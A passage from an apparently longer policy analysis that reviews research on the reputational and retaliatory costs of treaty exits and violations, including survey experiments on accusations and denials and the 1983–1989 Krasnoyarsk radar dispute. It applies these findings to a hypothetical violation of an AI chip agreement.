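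An average treaty has about 25 members. Over seven years, those members would together be expected to make 368 ratifications of treaties the departing state belonged to. After an exit they made 29 fewer, or roughly one per member. How much one missing ratification matters depends on the treaty's subject, but the count gives a treaty on road signs the same weight as a ban on a class of weapons. It also leaves out harder terms, which Mattes's results suggest may be an important part of the harm.

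The measure is also odd in that it counts only multilateral treaties. Joining a treaty with a hundred parties is not really a decision about any one of them, so it is a little surprising that one state's departure from a different treaty affects that decision. A count of two-party deals would better reflect what a great power would worry about losing, but Schmidt left them out because the UN records usually do not show which side ended them.

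### Which exits did more damage

The remaining members reacted more strongly when the departing state was a major power, when the treaty had many members, or when the treaty was the charter of an international organization. Schmidt attributes this to publicity. When a prominent state leaves a prominent treaty, the other members have to defend the treaty in public, which draws them into the dispute.

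This is the best statistical reason to think that power does not protect a state from the consequences of leaving an agreement. It is compatible with the alliance studies, in which major powers easily find partners, although they seem to conflict. So many states want to deal with a great power that it can lose a larger share of its agreements than other states do and still have plenty.

Schmidt also tested whether the damage stays in the field where it began, as Downs and Jones's theory of several reputations would suggest. States that left economic and security treaties went on to make fewer agreements on human rights and the environment too. Leaving human rights and environmental treaties had a much weaker effect on economic and security agreements. Schmidt argues that this is because leaving a trade or security treaty directly hurts the other members, whereas the harm from leaving an environmental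 treaty is spread over everyone.

Some treaties fall into both groups, such as a trade agreement with environmental rules. When Schmidt excluded these, the effects across fields weakened. Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. Schmidt's findings on "economic and security" exits are therefore almost entirely about economic exits, which provides little support for applying the spillover result to arms control.

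Schmidt also found that the effect was about the same whether or not the departing state changed leaders. At least for lawful exits, this counts against Brewster's suggestion that a new government may get a fresh start. The alliance research is less clear, because LeVeck and Narang's appendix shows that a leader's personal record also predicts fewer new alliances.

### Reputation or resentment?

Schmidt thinks that damaged relationships, rather than reputation, explain these results. When a state leaves a treaty, the other members feel let down, are left worse off, and become less willing to deal with that state. Withdrawal is public, so if it showed that a state's promises were unreliable, non-members could learn this as easily as members, but they did not react.

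France is the main example. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France was withdrawing from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces and that American troops had to leave. President Lyndon Johnson ordered officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still tried to punish France by pushing for larger concessions in later negotiations. The United States also used France's isolation to help push through a round of trade talks, and Britain took advantage of it to revive its bid to join the European Economic Community.

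States outside NATO behaved differently. In two months of heavy coverage of the crisis, the *Japan Times* reported no statements about it by Japanese officials. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until about 1970, when de Gaulle died, but returned to their earlier level by 1972.

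Punishing France by pushing for concessions is retaliation or a linkage penalty, not a reputational cost. If most of the 7.9 percent comes from such resentment, the purely reputational cost of leaving a treaty could be close to zero.

The lack of a reaction from non-members is good evidence about open withdrawal but weaker evidence about concealed violations. Schmidt notes that leaving instead of cheating may even signal respect for the principle that states should keep their agreements, so outsiders had little reason to think less of a state that left openly. A state that stays in a treaty and secretly violates it while claiming to comply has deceived its partners, and a non-member could reasonably trust it less as a result.

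It is also hard to say whether 7.9 percent is too high or too low as a guide to cheating. Deception should anger the members more than an announced departure, but a cheater, unlike a state that withdraws, can deny what it did.

### Recent American withdrawals

Schmidt's data end in 2010, before the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, the Paris climate agreement and the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The paper's account of reactions to the 2018 Iran decision fits the general pattern. The other parties expressed disappointment and reaffirmed the deal, and Iran's president said the US had destroyed mutual trust. Japan, which was not a party, worried mainly about whether the deal could survive. Australia's prime minister regretted the decision but pointed out that President Trump had promised it long before.

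Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the American exits of 2025 and 2026, and a seven-year comparison will not be possible until the 2030s. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty so that they can keep cooperating, but hinders negotiations in other areas by damaging relations with the state that left.

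Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, find that states often leave as a last attempt to force changes they could not get from inside. By then, their preferences have often drifted from those of the other members, and their relative power has often declined. This makes the effect of leaving hard to estimate, because a state that has drifted from its partners might sign fewer agreements with them whether it left or not. Schmidt checked for this in *Damaged Relations* by dating each exit two years early, and found no decline before the real exit in the main analysis. One of the smaller comparisons, the effect of human rights and environmental exits on economic and security agreements, did show an earlier decline.

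When a state leaves an agreement, the institution may suffer less than the state's relationships. Arias reports in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that public support around the world for global agreements stays largely intact when the United States pulls out. Arias also thinks waves of further withdrawals are unlikely. This is reassuring about the agreements, but it doesn't show how far others will trust future American commitments.

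US law may make that trust slow to rebuild. The United States is on course to leave the UN's 1992 climate convention in early 2027. According to The Nation (2026), a later president would again need 67 Senate votes to rejoin. Foreign governments that liked the next president would still have reason to ask whether the following president would keep American promises.

If LeVeck and Narang are right, the number of recent exits could also make each one less informative about the state that left. Governments that see several powers abandoning commitments at the same time may attribute the exits to the circumstances of the period. A great power that broke a chip agreement in such a period might suffer less reputational damage than one that did so while others were keeping their agreements.

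### Violations that never enter the data

Alliance researchers mostly study open acts such as publicly abandoning an ally, which differ from hiding a weapons program and are harder to deny. Kimball and Alatassi count 66 broken alliances in the period they study, only 15 of them broken during a war. In the records LeVeck and Narang use, a state is a violator if it unilaterally declares an alliance over. The only American violation listed, dated 1980, is presumably the end of the defense treaty with Taiwan, which the US government terminated with the year's notice the treaty required.

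Undiscovered cheating goes into the records as compliance. In Schmidt's data, a state that stops complying but never files a notice of withdrawal also still appears as a member. Schmidt thinks the estimated effect is too small because the data leave out these controversial cases but include exits from treaties nobody cared about.

The hardest problem in measuring reputational damage is that governments that expect to lose the most tend not to break agreements, so their losses are never observed. Suppose ten governments could each gain 50 by breaking an agreement, and all of them know they would be found out. Five would lose 100 in reputation and five would lose 20, so only the second five break it. A researcher who studied those five would report an average loss of 20, although the average for all ten would be 60 and fear of reputational damage prevented half the possible violations.

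The researcher's figure of 20 would still be a reasonable forecast of what happens to the next state that cheats, but a poor guide to how much cheating reputation prevents. These studies are therefore more useful for predicting what a great power would suffer after tampering with its chips than for predicting whether the prospect of exposure would stop it.

Some of the missing evidence may be in how states write their agreements. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders foresee the high costs of breaking a promise and so carefully design alliances they expect to honor. A government worried about its reputation might likewise sign a chip agreement only after narrowing its obligations, and would then commit few violations.

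Some leaders have accepted heavy losses to protect a reputation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues, about reputations for resolve, that American leaders in Vietnam and Soviet leaders in Afghanistan sincerely cared how others would judge their countries, which is puzzling if reputations do not exist. Such concern can deter leaders even if it is mistaken, as a skeptic like Press could answer that it was. A government that expects to lose 100 from a violation will comply even if the real loss would have been 20, at least until it sees another government cheat and get away with it.

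Kimball and Alatassi cite research by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds on alliances in wartime between 1816 and 1944, which found that major powers were more likely than minor ones to break their commitments, especially those to minor powers. Leeds suggests this is because major powers are harder for others to punish. If so, many great powers may have little to lose by breaking an agreement.

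## How audiences respond to accusations and denials

A government accused of secret cheating can reply that nothing happened, that someone else did it, or that it had a good reason. How much its reputation suffers depends on whom other people believe.

*Strategies of Contestation* (Morse and Pratt 2022) divides the path from a violation to political harm into four steps: (1) someone discovers the violation and makes it public, (2) the audience concludes that the accused state was responsible, (3) the audience thinks worse of that state, and (4) people act on their new opinion in a way that hurts it. In the condition for compliance given earlier, the first two steps make up q, the chance that others will expose a violation and be believed. The last two determine the size of the reputational cost and of any retaliation.

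Political scientists use survey experiments to test how audiences respond to accusations and denials. They give people short news stories about an accusation, vary one detail, such as who made it or how the accused government replied, and compare readers' responses. Because each person gets a version at random, a large difference in responses is probably due to that detail.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether people hear an accusation, because the researchers make sure that everyone does. Outside a survey, this depends on the news. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) describes research by Christoph Mikulaschek and Michal Parizek on a UN General Assembly resolution that condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Approval of Russia's leaders fell in countries where media coverage of the UN was one-sided, but the effect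 was weaker elsewhere.

### Who makes the accusation

Chaudoin and Lim's experiment took place in swing states, influential countries that are not firmly aligned with either side. Fontaine and McKinley (2025) list six: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. An accusation against Russia will change few minds in Norway or Russia, but it might change more in these countries.

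In October 2024, Chaudoin and Lim surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others read the same sentence with the International Criminal Court (ICC) as the accuser.

On average, people who read the American accusation thought Russian guilt less likely than people who read no accusation did, and they were less willing to support sanctions on Russia or aid to Ukraine. The ICC's accusation had almost no effect on average on belief in Russian guilt. Its effects on support for sanctions and aid were mostly positive but often too small to distinguish from chance.

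Chaudoin and Lim explain this with a model in which each person starts with two beliefs, one about whether the accused is guilty and one about how accurate the accuser is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines them:

new belief = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the person's earlier belief that the accused is guilty, a is the share of guilty states that the source would accuse, and b is the share of innocent states that it would accuse.

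Suppose a newspaper reader in Jakarta thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a great power has tampered with its AI chips. An international inspectorate then accuses that power. The reader thinks the inspectorate accuses 90 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent, so the reader's estimate rises to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

The accusation might instead come from a rival government that the reader thinks accuses 50 percent of the guilty and 70 percent of the innocent. The reader's estimate of the probability of tampering would then fall from 0.40 to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.42), or about 0.32.

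An accusation lowers the reader's belief that the state is guilty only if the reader's distrust of the rival is extreme. The reader must think the rival is more likely to accuse an innocent state than a guilty one, perhaps because it invents charges freely but keeps quiet about real violations to protect its intelligence sources. If the reader thought the rival accused both equally often, the accusation would carry no information and the belief would stay at 0.4. Chaudoin and Lim's version of the model uses a single accuracy figure for each source, and accusations backfire when that figure is below 50 percent.

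The effect of an accusation also depends on what people believed beforehand. A reader who already put the chance of guilt at 0.9 would move only to about 0.98 after hearing from the inspectorate. The model therefore predicts that accusations will be most persuasive to people who trust the accuser but doubt the charge. It predicts the most backlash among people who distrust the accuser but had leaned toward believing the charge.

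The ICC results fit this fairly well. On a 100-point scale, belief in Russian guilt rose from about 62 to 65 among people who trusted the court but had doubted Russia's guilt, and fell from about 77 to 74 among people who distrusted the court but had thought Russia guilty. Each change was only borderline significant, but the difference between the two groups was clear. The changes cancel out in an average across everyone. The American accusation did not raise belief in guilt in any group, and belief fell by more than 4 points among people who distrusted the United States but thought Russia guilty.

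The accusations also changed opinions of the accusers. Trust in the ICC as a source rose by about 1.8 points out of 100 among people who read its accusation, while trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 among those who read the American one. The model had not quite predicted this, since the ICC started with more trust and so should have had less to gain. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that people assume a court has weighed the evidence before it accuses anyone. People might assume the same of an international chip inspectorate, which might then gain trust each time it reported carefully.

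All these effects are small. By October 2024 people had heard about the war for more than two and a half years, and the one-sentence accusation came with no evidence. Some respondents may also have been expressing irritation with the United States rather than changing their minds about Russia. A new accusation with photographs of opened chips could have more effect. But if the US government published the photographs, some people in swing states would probably trust them less for that reason.

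### How the accused replies

*Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) sorts accused governments' replies into three types. In a denial, the government disputes the facts. In a validity challenge, it attacks the rule itself or the body that enforces it. In an applicability challenge, it accepts the rule in general but argues that special circumstances excuse this case. For example, a government caught with opened chips could claim that they broke in transit, that the agreement was a scheme to hold it back, or that its engineers were only looking for a foreign backdoor.

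In September 2024, Morse and Pratt gave about 2,800 Americans two stories set five years in the future. In one, an unnamed country's troops may have invaded a neighbor, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, a government was imprisoning its opponents. The accused government either declined to comment or gave one of three replies. In the invasion story, it blamed separatists, called the old limits on military force obsolete, or claimed to be defending itself against countries that harbored terrorists. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a UN expert body.

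Respondents rated four actions their government could take: publicly demanding that the country stop, trying to expel it from the UN Human Rights Council, imposing economic penalties, and giving material support to the victims. Morse and Pratt combined the ratings into one measure of willingness to punish. A change of 0.16 on this measure is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another.

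| Reply | Change in willingness to punish, compared with no comment | After a UN rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | −0.16 | No reduction left |
| Validity challenge | Slightly negative, not significant | No significant change |
| Applicability challenge | −0.28 | About −0.18 |

Denials worked by making people less sure that the government had committed the violation, while pleas of special circumstances made them less outraged by it. The UN body could restore certainty by citing physical evidence and witnesses, but it had more trouble persuading people that the excuse was bad. Reminding respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias did not significantly weaken its rebuttals.

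The stories also varied in whether the accused country had a history of obeying international law, so the effects of its responses can be roughly compared with the effect of its reputation. A denial reduced willingness to punish slightly less than a good record did, while an applicability challenge reduced it about 50 percent more than a good record.

Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with foreign-policy officials, whom they recruited through LinkedIn. They sent about 22,000 messages and received 285 usable responses, more than half from Americans. The overall pattern was similar. Among officials from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and other countries of the Global North, applicability challenges had a large effect, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and denials had little. Among officials from countries of the Global South, such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria,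 denials had a large effect and applicability challenges had little.

With so few officials, those regional differences could easily be due to chance. But in the Global South group, only certainty about the facts, not outrage, predicted willingness to punish. If larger samples confirm this, evidence that settles the facts would be especially valuable for convincing officials in swing states.

Some of these findings may not carry over to chips. Morse and Pratt limit their theory to prominent accusations under long-established rules, and expect violations of newer or disputed rules to cause less backlash. Initial outrage would probably also be lower because opening a processor doesn't kill anyone. Morse and Pratt also note that attacking a rule directly is easier when audiences are only weakly committed to it. Validity challenges failed against the ban on invading other countries, but they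 might work much better against a recent chip agreement that most swing states had no part in writing.

The UN's success in countering denials may also be hard to repeat. Morse said in UC Santa Barbara's *How information disorder shapes global politics* that it is becoming harder to tell who is credible and harder to get even a credible message through.

### Why governments deny the obvious

In 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia supported separatists in eastern Ukraine. Outside observers soon identified them, but the Russian government denied their presence for more than a year. It also repeatedly denied US accusations that one of its missiles violated an arms treaty. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, tested whether such denials achieve anything when the evidence is already public.

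In one experiment, 954 Americans read that ships had attacked US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two of them, and that independent observers thought the ships looked Iranian. Half also read that Iran had claimed responsibility, and the other half that it had denied involvement. The denial lowered the desire for an escalatory response by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale and reduced support for an airstrike by 22 percent. In a second version with 477 people, in which the ships looked Qatari, the denial's effect was about one and a half times as large.

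Doubt about who was responsible accounted for roughly a third of the effect in the Iranian case and 60 percent in the Qatari one. Saving face accounted for a little over a fifth in both. Bloch and McManus compare this to a professor who forbids outside reading in class. The professor can pretend not to notice a student looking at a phone, but can't as easily ignore one holding up a newspaper. A denial likewise lets the injured government hold back without seeming to tolerate open defiance. People also felt less insulted when the attacker denied the attack, though this mattered less.

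Stronger evidence removed most of the benefit of denial. In a third experiment, 492 people read that ships' crews had identified the attackers as Iranian, and that satellite images, other governments' intelligence and independent reporters all pointed to Iran. The denial reduced the desire for escalation by only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It still made people less certain that Iran was responsible.

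These figures probably exaggerate what a chip violator would gain by denial. Bloch and McManus compared denial with an open claim of responsibility, which can sound like a boast, and a government caught tampering would be unlikely to boast. Their results also conflict with an earlier experiment by Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon, in which American support for striking Russia after an explosion at a NATO base was about the same whether Russia claimed the attack or denied it.

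Bloch and McManus measured the desire for retaliation in the attacked country, so their results bear more on P than on R. They expect face and insult to matter little to countries that were not attacked. Doubt should matter to those countries at least as much as to the attacked country, partly because a government that wants to stay out of a dispute has a motive to find the evidence unconvincing.

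### Defending a violation at home

A government's reply to an accusation usually has to satisfy both voters and foreigners. In a 2022 study, Morse and Pratt asked 2,529 Americans to imagine that an expert body had found that the United States violated its commitments on torture, trade or chemical weapons. In the chemical weapons scenario, the government had failed to destroy its stockpile.

Some respondents read nothing about the government's reply. Others read that the government had apologized or promised to do better, that it had fired a low-level official who failed to follow policy, or that it had put national interests first or rejected the experts' authority. Every type of reply raised support for the government compared with no reported reply, but a finding that no violation had occurred raised it more. The effects were similar for chemical weapons, trade and torture.

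When a government apologized or promised to do better, the share of respondents who thought another violation was likely fell from over 60 percent to 45 percent. Defiance convinced more people that the government looked after its citizens, but also made them expect more violations. Respondents with hawkish views gave a government less credit for being honest and law-abiding, so a leader who depends on hawkish voters has less reason to apologize.

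A great power caught tampering would face the same choice. If foreign governments interpret defiance as these Americans did, a defiant speech that is popular at home will make other countries less likely to trust the government's next promise. Blaming a subordinate avoids this problem, because it improved opinions of the government's honesty, competence, loyalty to citizens and likelihood of future compliance. A government could therefore be tempted to claim that a few engineers had disobeyed orders, provided the evidence did not show who gave them.

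### How far one violation spreads

Wanting to punish a state is different from expecting it to break its next promise. Two matching surveys in late 2016 measured that expectation directly, with 1,098 respondents in the United States and 1,000 in South Korea.

The Americans read that South Korea had signed a security treaty banning the mistreatment of prisoners of war. Some then read that an independent organization had reported that South Korea kept the treaty, and others that it had reported a violation in South Korea's treatment of captured North Korean agents. Both groups read that the two countries were considering a new agreement to protect historical monuments in wartime. Those who read about the violation rated South Korea's chance of keeping the new agreement 23 percentage points lower than those who read about compliance.

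That is a large drop for a single violation by an ally, but it seemed to be smaller for agreements on less related subjects. Among Americans who had read about the violation, expectations were about 5 points higher for the monuments agreement than for a new agreement on prisoners, and another 10 points higher for an agreement on tariffs. This fits Downs and Jones's view that states have several reputations. Some of the difference may have another cause, since Americans might expect South Korea to keep a trade agreement more reliably than a prisoner agreement even if it had never broken either. But many respondents said in written comments that they saw the subjects as separate.

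South Koreans read the same stories and guessed what Americans would think. They correctly expected the violation to reduce Americans' trust in their country, but they overestimated how far the damage would spread, expecting Americans to be about as suspicious over tariffs as over monuments.

Leaders who share this exaggerated fear may cheat less. But South Koreans have particular reason to worry about American opinion, because their country depends on the United States for its defense. People in a great power may worry less about what other countries think.

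### Survey answers and government policy

Most of these experiments used American respondents, and their results may not hold in other countries. According to a review by Chilton and Linos, appeals to international law move American opinion toward compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points. Results elsewhere are more mixed, with some backlash where international law is highly politicized.

A larger problem is that people give up nothing by supporting sanctions in a survey. The governments of the four countries that Chaudoin and Lim surveyed had to make real decisions about Ukraine, and those decisions had little obvious connection to their citizens' answers.

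| Country | Public trust in the US as a source (0–100) | Public trust in the ICC (0–100) | 2022 UN resolutions condemning the invasion | Aid to Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 68 | 73 | Abstained | Non-military only |
| South Africa | 53 | 63 | Abstained | None |
| Indonesia | 44 | 59 | In favor | None |
| Turkey | 36 | 55 | In favor | Some military and non-military |

Public opinion in India, Turkey, South Africa and Indonesia did not match how their governments voted on condemning Russia. Trust in the United States was highest in India, which abstained, and lowest in Turkey, which voted to condemn Russia and supplied Ukraine with drones. Support for sanctions was highest in South Africa, which also abstained, and lowest in Indonesia, which voted in favor of condemning Russia. None of the four countries joined the sanctions, even though the average respondent was neutral about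 them and thought Russia had probably committed war crimes.

Four countries are too few to show that public opinion has no influence, and their governments might have been friendlier to Russia if they had ignored it. But other interests clearly mattered. India was importing Russian oil, and the US government later threatened India with heavy tariffs to make it buy less.

Exposed chip tampering would probably meet the same obstacle. A swing state that bought its computing equipment from the violator could be fully convinced by the inspectors' report and still decide that it would do itself too much harm by responding. Even if nobody in that government believed the violator's denial, officials could use it to claim that the facts were still in dispute.

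## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, and accused the Soviet Union of violating the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Soviet officials denied the violation for six years before the foreign minister admitted it to the Soviet parliament. Many of the two governments' internal papers on the dispute are now public, so researchers can compare what officials told the world with what they told one another.

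### Where a radar could stand

The ABM Treaty barred each superpower from building a missile defense for its whole territory. If both accepted that they could not stop the other's missiles, they might later agree to have fewer missiles. Radars complicated the negotiations because both countries wanted them to warn of an attack, but a large radar in the right place could also direct interceptors at incoming warheads, a job known as battle management.

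The negotiators used location to separate early-warning radars from those used for missile defense. Article VI(b) of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward." An outward-facing radar on the border gives plenty of warning but is poorly placed to manage the defense of cities and missile bases far behind it.

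The rule also gave each side time to react. Large radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defense, so one in a forbidden place would be an early sign that a country was preparing to break out of the treaty. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, Nitze and Timbie gave this lead time as the reason for the radar limits.

The Krasnoyarsk radar broke both parts of the rule. It was almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, and it faced that border across the Soviet interior.

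The Soviets seem to have chosen the Krasnoyarsk site for mundane reasons. Their military had a gap in its warning coverage to the northeast, and a legal site in the far north would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) quotes two former Soviet arms-control experts who wrote that the defense minister and the General Staff chose the site mainly because of cost. According to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010), the CIA came to much the same conclusion in June 1986, but its report stayed secret until 2000. In the meantime, twenty US senators told President Reagan that the radar was probably meant for battle management, which would have been a far more threatening violation.

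### The cover story and the internal note

Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The excuse was well chosen, because the treaty's negotiators had exempted such radars when they agreed to limit the power of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish. The exemption appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Satellite photographs could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but its purpose was easier to dispute. American negotiators later regretted that the two sides had not agreed on criteria in 1972. Hammer, in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, blamed the cover story on that failure and warned that the problem would recur if they failed again.

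Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, at first continued to deny the violation. That July, he wrote to American scientists that his country "unswervingly observes the spirit and letter" of the treaty, in a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Urge U.S. to Affirm ABM Treaty*.

In a note dated December 24, 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on defense, conceded to his superiors that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced into the country. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, had listed Soviet violations in a speech that November, and Katayev went through the charges one by one. He added that Soviet officials had given the Americans many explanations about space tracking and that the Americans did not accept them. The National Security Archive has published the note.

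In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take members of Congress, scientists and journalists to the site. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video, and nobody interfered. The next month Gorbachev told Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that only dismantling the radar would do.

By then senior officials in Moscow were discussing what they could get in exchange for the radar. On November 21, 1987, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and five colleagues signed a memo, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). They suggested that both countries stop work on disputed radars. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. The memo is entirely about dealing with Washington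 and does not mention what any other government thought of the radar.

### The counter-charge over Thule

The Soviet government had its own accusation. The United States had installed a phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in England, and neither place is on the edge of American territory.

Shultz and Shevardnadze argued about this in Washington in September 1988, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Americans said that both sites had radars before 1972 and that the treaty allowed their modernization. Viktor Karpov, the Soviet Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, answered that none of the five old radars had been a phased array and that the new ones were far more powerful. Shevardnadze proposed a visit to Thule and promised to drop the complaint if Soviet experts found no violation. Shultz replied that "what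 you see is not as important as what we say."

The Soviet complaint had some merit. The treaty's modernization clause covers anti-missile systems and their components but does not mention early-warning radars, and replacing an old radar with a much more powerful one of a different type looks a lot like deploying a new one. But even if the Soviets were right about Thule, Krasnoyarsk would still have been illegal. The counter-charge was more useful in bargaining, and to anyone who wanted to treat both superpowers as equally guilty.

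### What exposure cost

The exposed violation did the Soviet Union very little harm at first. Podvig (2000) points out in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* that US-Soviet relations were already so bad in 1983 that the accusation could hardly worsen them. In December 1987, four years after the accusation and with the radar still standing, the two countries signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan remarked the same month that nobody could have confidence in agreements if a country chose which provisions to obey.

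The violation embarrassed the Americans most inclined to defend arms control. Paul Warnke, President Carter's former chief arms negotiator, testified to Congress at least twice that the radar broke the treaty. Krepon also lists McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith, the ABM Treaty's American negotiator, among those who said so in print. In 1987 the House voted unanimously, and the Senate overwhelmingly, to endorse Reagan's finding of a violation. Soviet diplomats therefore had almost nobody in Washington to argue their side.

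Reagan's officials also used the radar to argue for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* (1989). This may not have helped them much, since Congress consistently gave the program less money than the administration requested.

There is much less evidence about US allies. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times expected that ending the ABM Treaty would cause turmoil among them, so a severe American response might have lost Washington more allied goodwill than the radar had lost Moscow. In September 1989 American officials briefed allied representatives on new Soviet concessions, including a promise to dismantle the radar. The record at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1989) includes the remark "I hope we won't hear any more about dragging our feet," so someone had evidently been complaining that the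 United States was too slow on arms control. None of these papers mentions an ally turning down an agreement with Moscow or asking for tougher terms because of Krasnoyarsk.

Washington also found it hard to retaliate. In July 1988 Reagan's advisers debated whether to declare the radar a material breach, which would have given the United States the right to suspend all or part of the treaty. *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a staff paper forwarded by Powell, reported that most government experts thought the radar qualified. But no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty, and nobody had a weapons program to propose in response. Some officials feared that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would make the United States look weak.

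The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed the declaration. They argued that the Soviets could build a nationwide defense fairly quickly if the treaty ended, while the United States did not want to start any project the treaty banned. The Pentagon's civilian leaders, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the Soviets should not profit from illegal behavior.

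The Americans had detected the violation and agreed among themselves that it was one, but the obvious punishment would have hurt them too. Iklé had described a very similar problem in 1961. Reagan put off the decision. Two days before leaving office in January 1989, he wrote in his diary that there was no time left to declare a material breach, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on those weeks.

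The most serious penalty was the American refusal to sign the next treaty. On August 31, 1988, after a week of talks in Geneva, the American delegation declared that the United States could not conclude a START or Defense and Space agreement as long as the radar existed (Federation of American Scientists, *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review*, 1988). START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was meant to cut long-range nuclear arsenals by about half, and the Defense and Space talks concerned missile defenses.

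The American threat to withhold START hurt Moscow less than it might seem, at least for the first year. Negotiations continued, and the treaty was not ready to sign anyway, partly because the Soviets insisted on tying it to limits on American missile defenses.

### From space center to demolition

During the Geneva talks Karpov had lunch alone with William Burns, the head of the American delegation. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Karpov said the Soviets recognized the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to limit its beam so that it could track only objects in space, and later suggested that the two countries run it together. He also said a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it, and asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if Moscow gave way.

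In September Shevardnadze promoted Gorbachev's proposal to turn the site into an international space research center. He complained that an "uproar of accusations" had forced the Soviet government to answer in public when it would have preferred to settle the matter quietly. Shultz did not object to a research center, provided that no part of a working phased-array radar remained.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the next session records that the Soviets offered to dismantle the transmitting antenna but wanted to keep the building. The Americans wanted both the transmitter and the receiver gone. Nitze and Timbie's list included the two antennas and the two buildings on which they were mounted. If the buildings stayed, the Soviets could restore the radar much faster than they could build a new one, and the rest of the world would get less warning.

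In October 1988 the Soviet government gave the station to its Academy of Sciences, still without admitting a violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*.

The Soviet Union gave in a year later, in September 1989, when Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that it would dismantle the radar without conditions. At a meeting in Wyoming that month, Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the radar was for early warning and that its builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money.

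On October 23 Shevardnadze publicly called the radar, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, "an open violation of ABM." The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* quotes him presenting this as proof of a policy of admitting mistakes and correcting them. An American source did not report evidence that demolition had begun until May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Bush and Gorbachev signed START on July 31, 1991.

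### Why Moscow gave way

Reputational damage is one possible explanation. Karpov's plea to Burns and Shevardnadze's complaint to Shultz both suggest that Soviet officials disliked the publicity. In his *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, Shevardnadze (1989) also told the deputies that a country wanting to belong to the civilized world had to consider how others perceived its words and actions.

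But the episode shows little sign of a reputational cost in the strict sense. American officials refused to conclude START while the radar stood, and they demanded its demolition. If their main worry had been that the Soviets broke promises, demolishing the radar would have only partly relieved it. Their position makes more sense as retaliation meant to force the Soviets to correct the violation.

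The test that Downs and Jones suggest, looking at where other governments pull back, does not show whether the United States held back START out of worry about Soviet compliance or to put pressure on Moscow. START was the treaty under which another Soviet violation would have hurt the United States most, but it was also the one Gorbachev badly wanted, so either motive would have led Washington to hold it back.

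The second explanation, American bargaining pressure, has better support. Soviet officials had hinted by July 1988 that they would remove the radar as part of a strategic treaty. In 1990 officials from both countries described the dismantling as an attempt to clear the way for START. Krepon also thinks Gorbachev needed that treaty and agreed to demolish the radar to get it.

Pressure alone does not explain when the Soviets gave up the radar. By August 1988 the Americans had been demanding its demolition for more than five years, and the Soviets held out for another year after the formal threat. The Soviets had also wanted a ten-year commitment to the ABM Treaty in return, but they gave up the radar without getting it.

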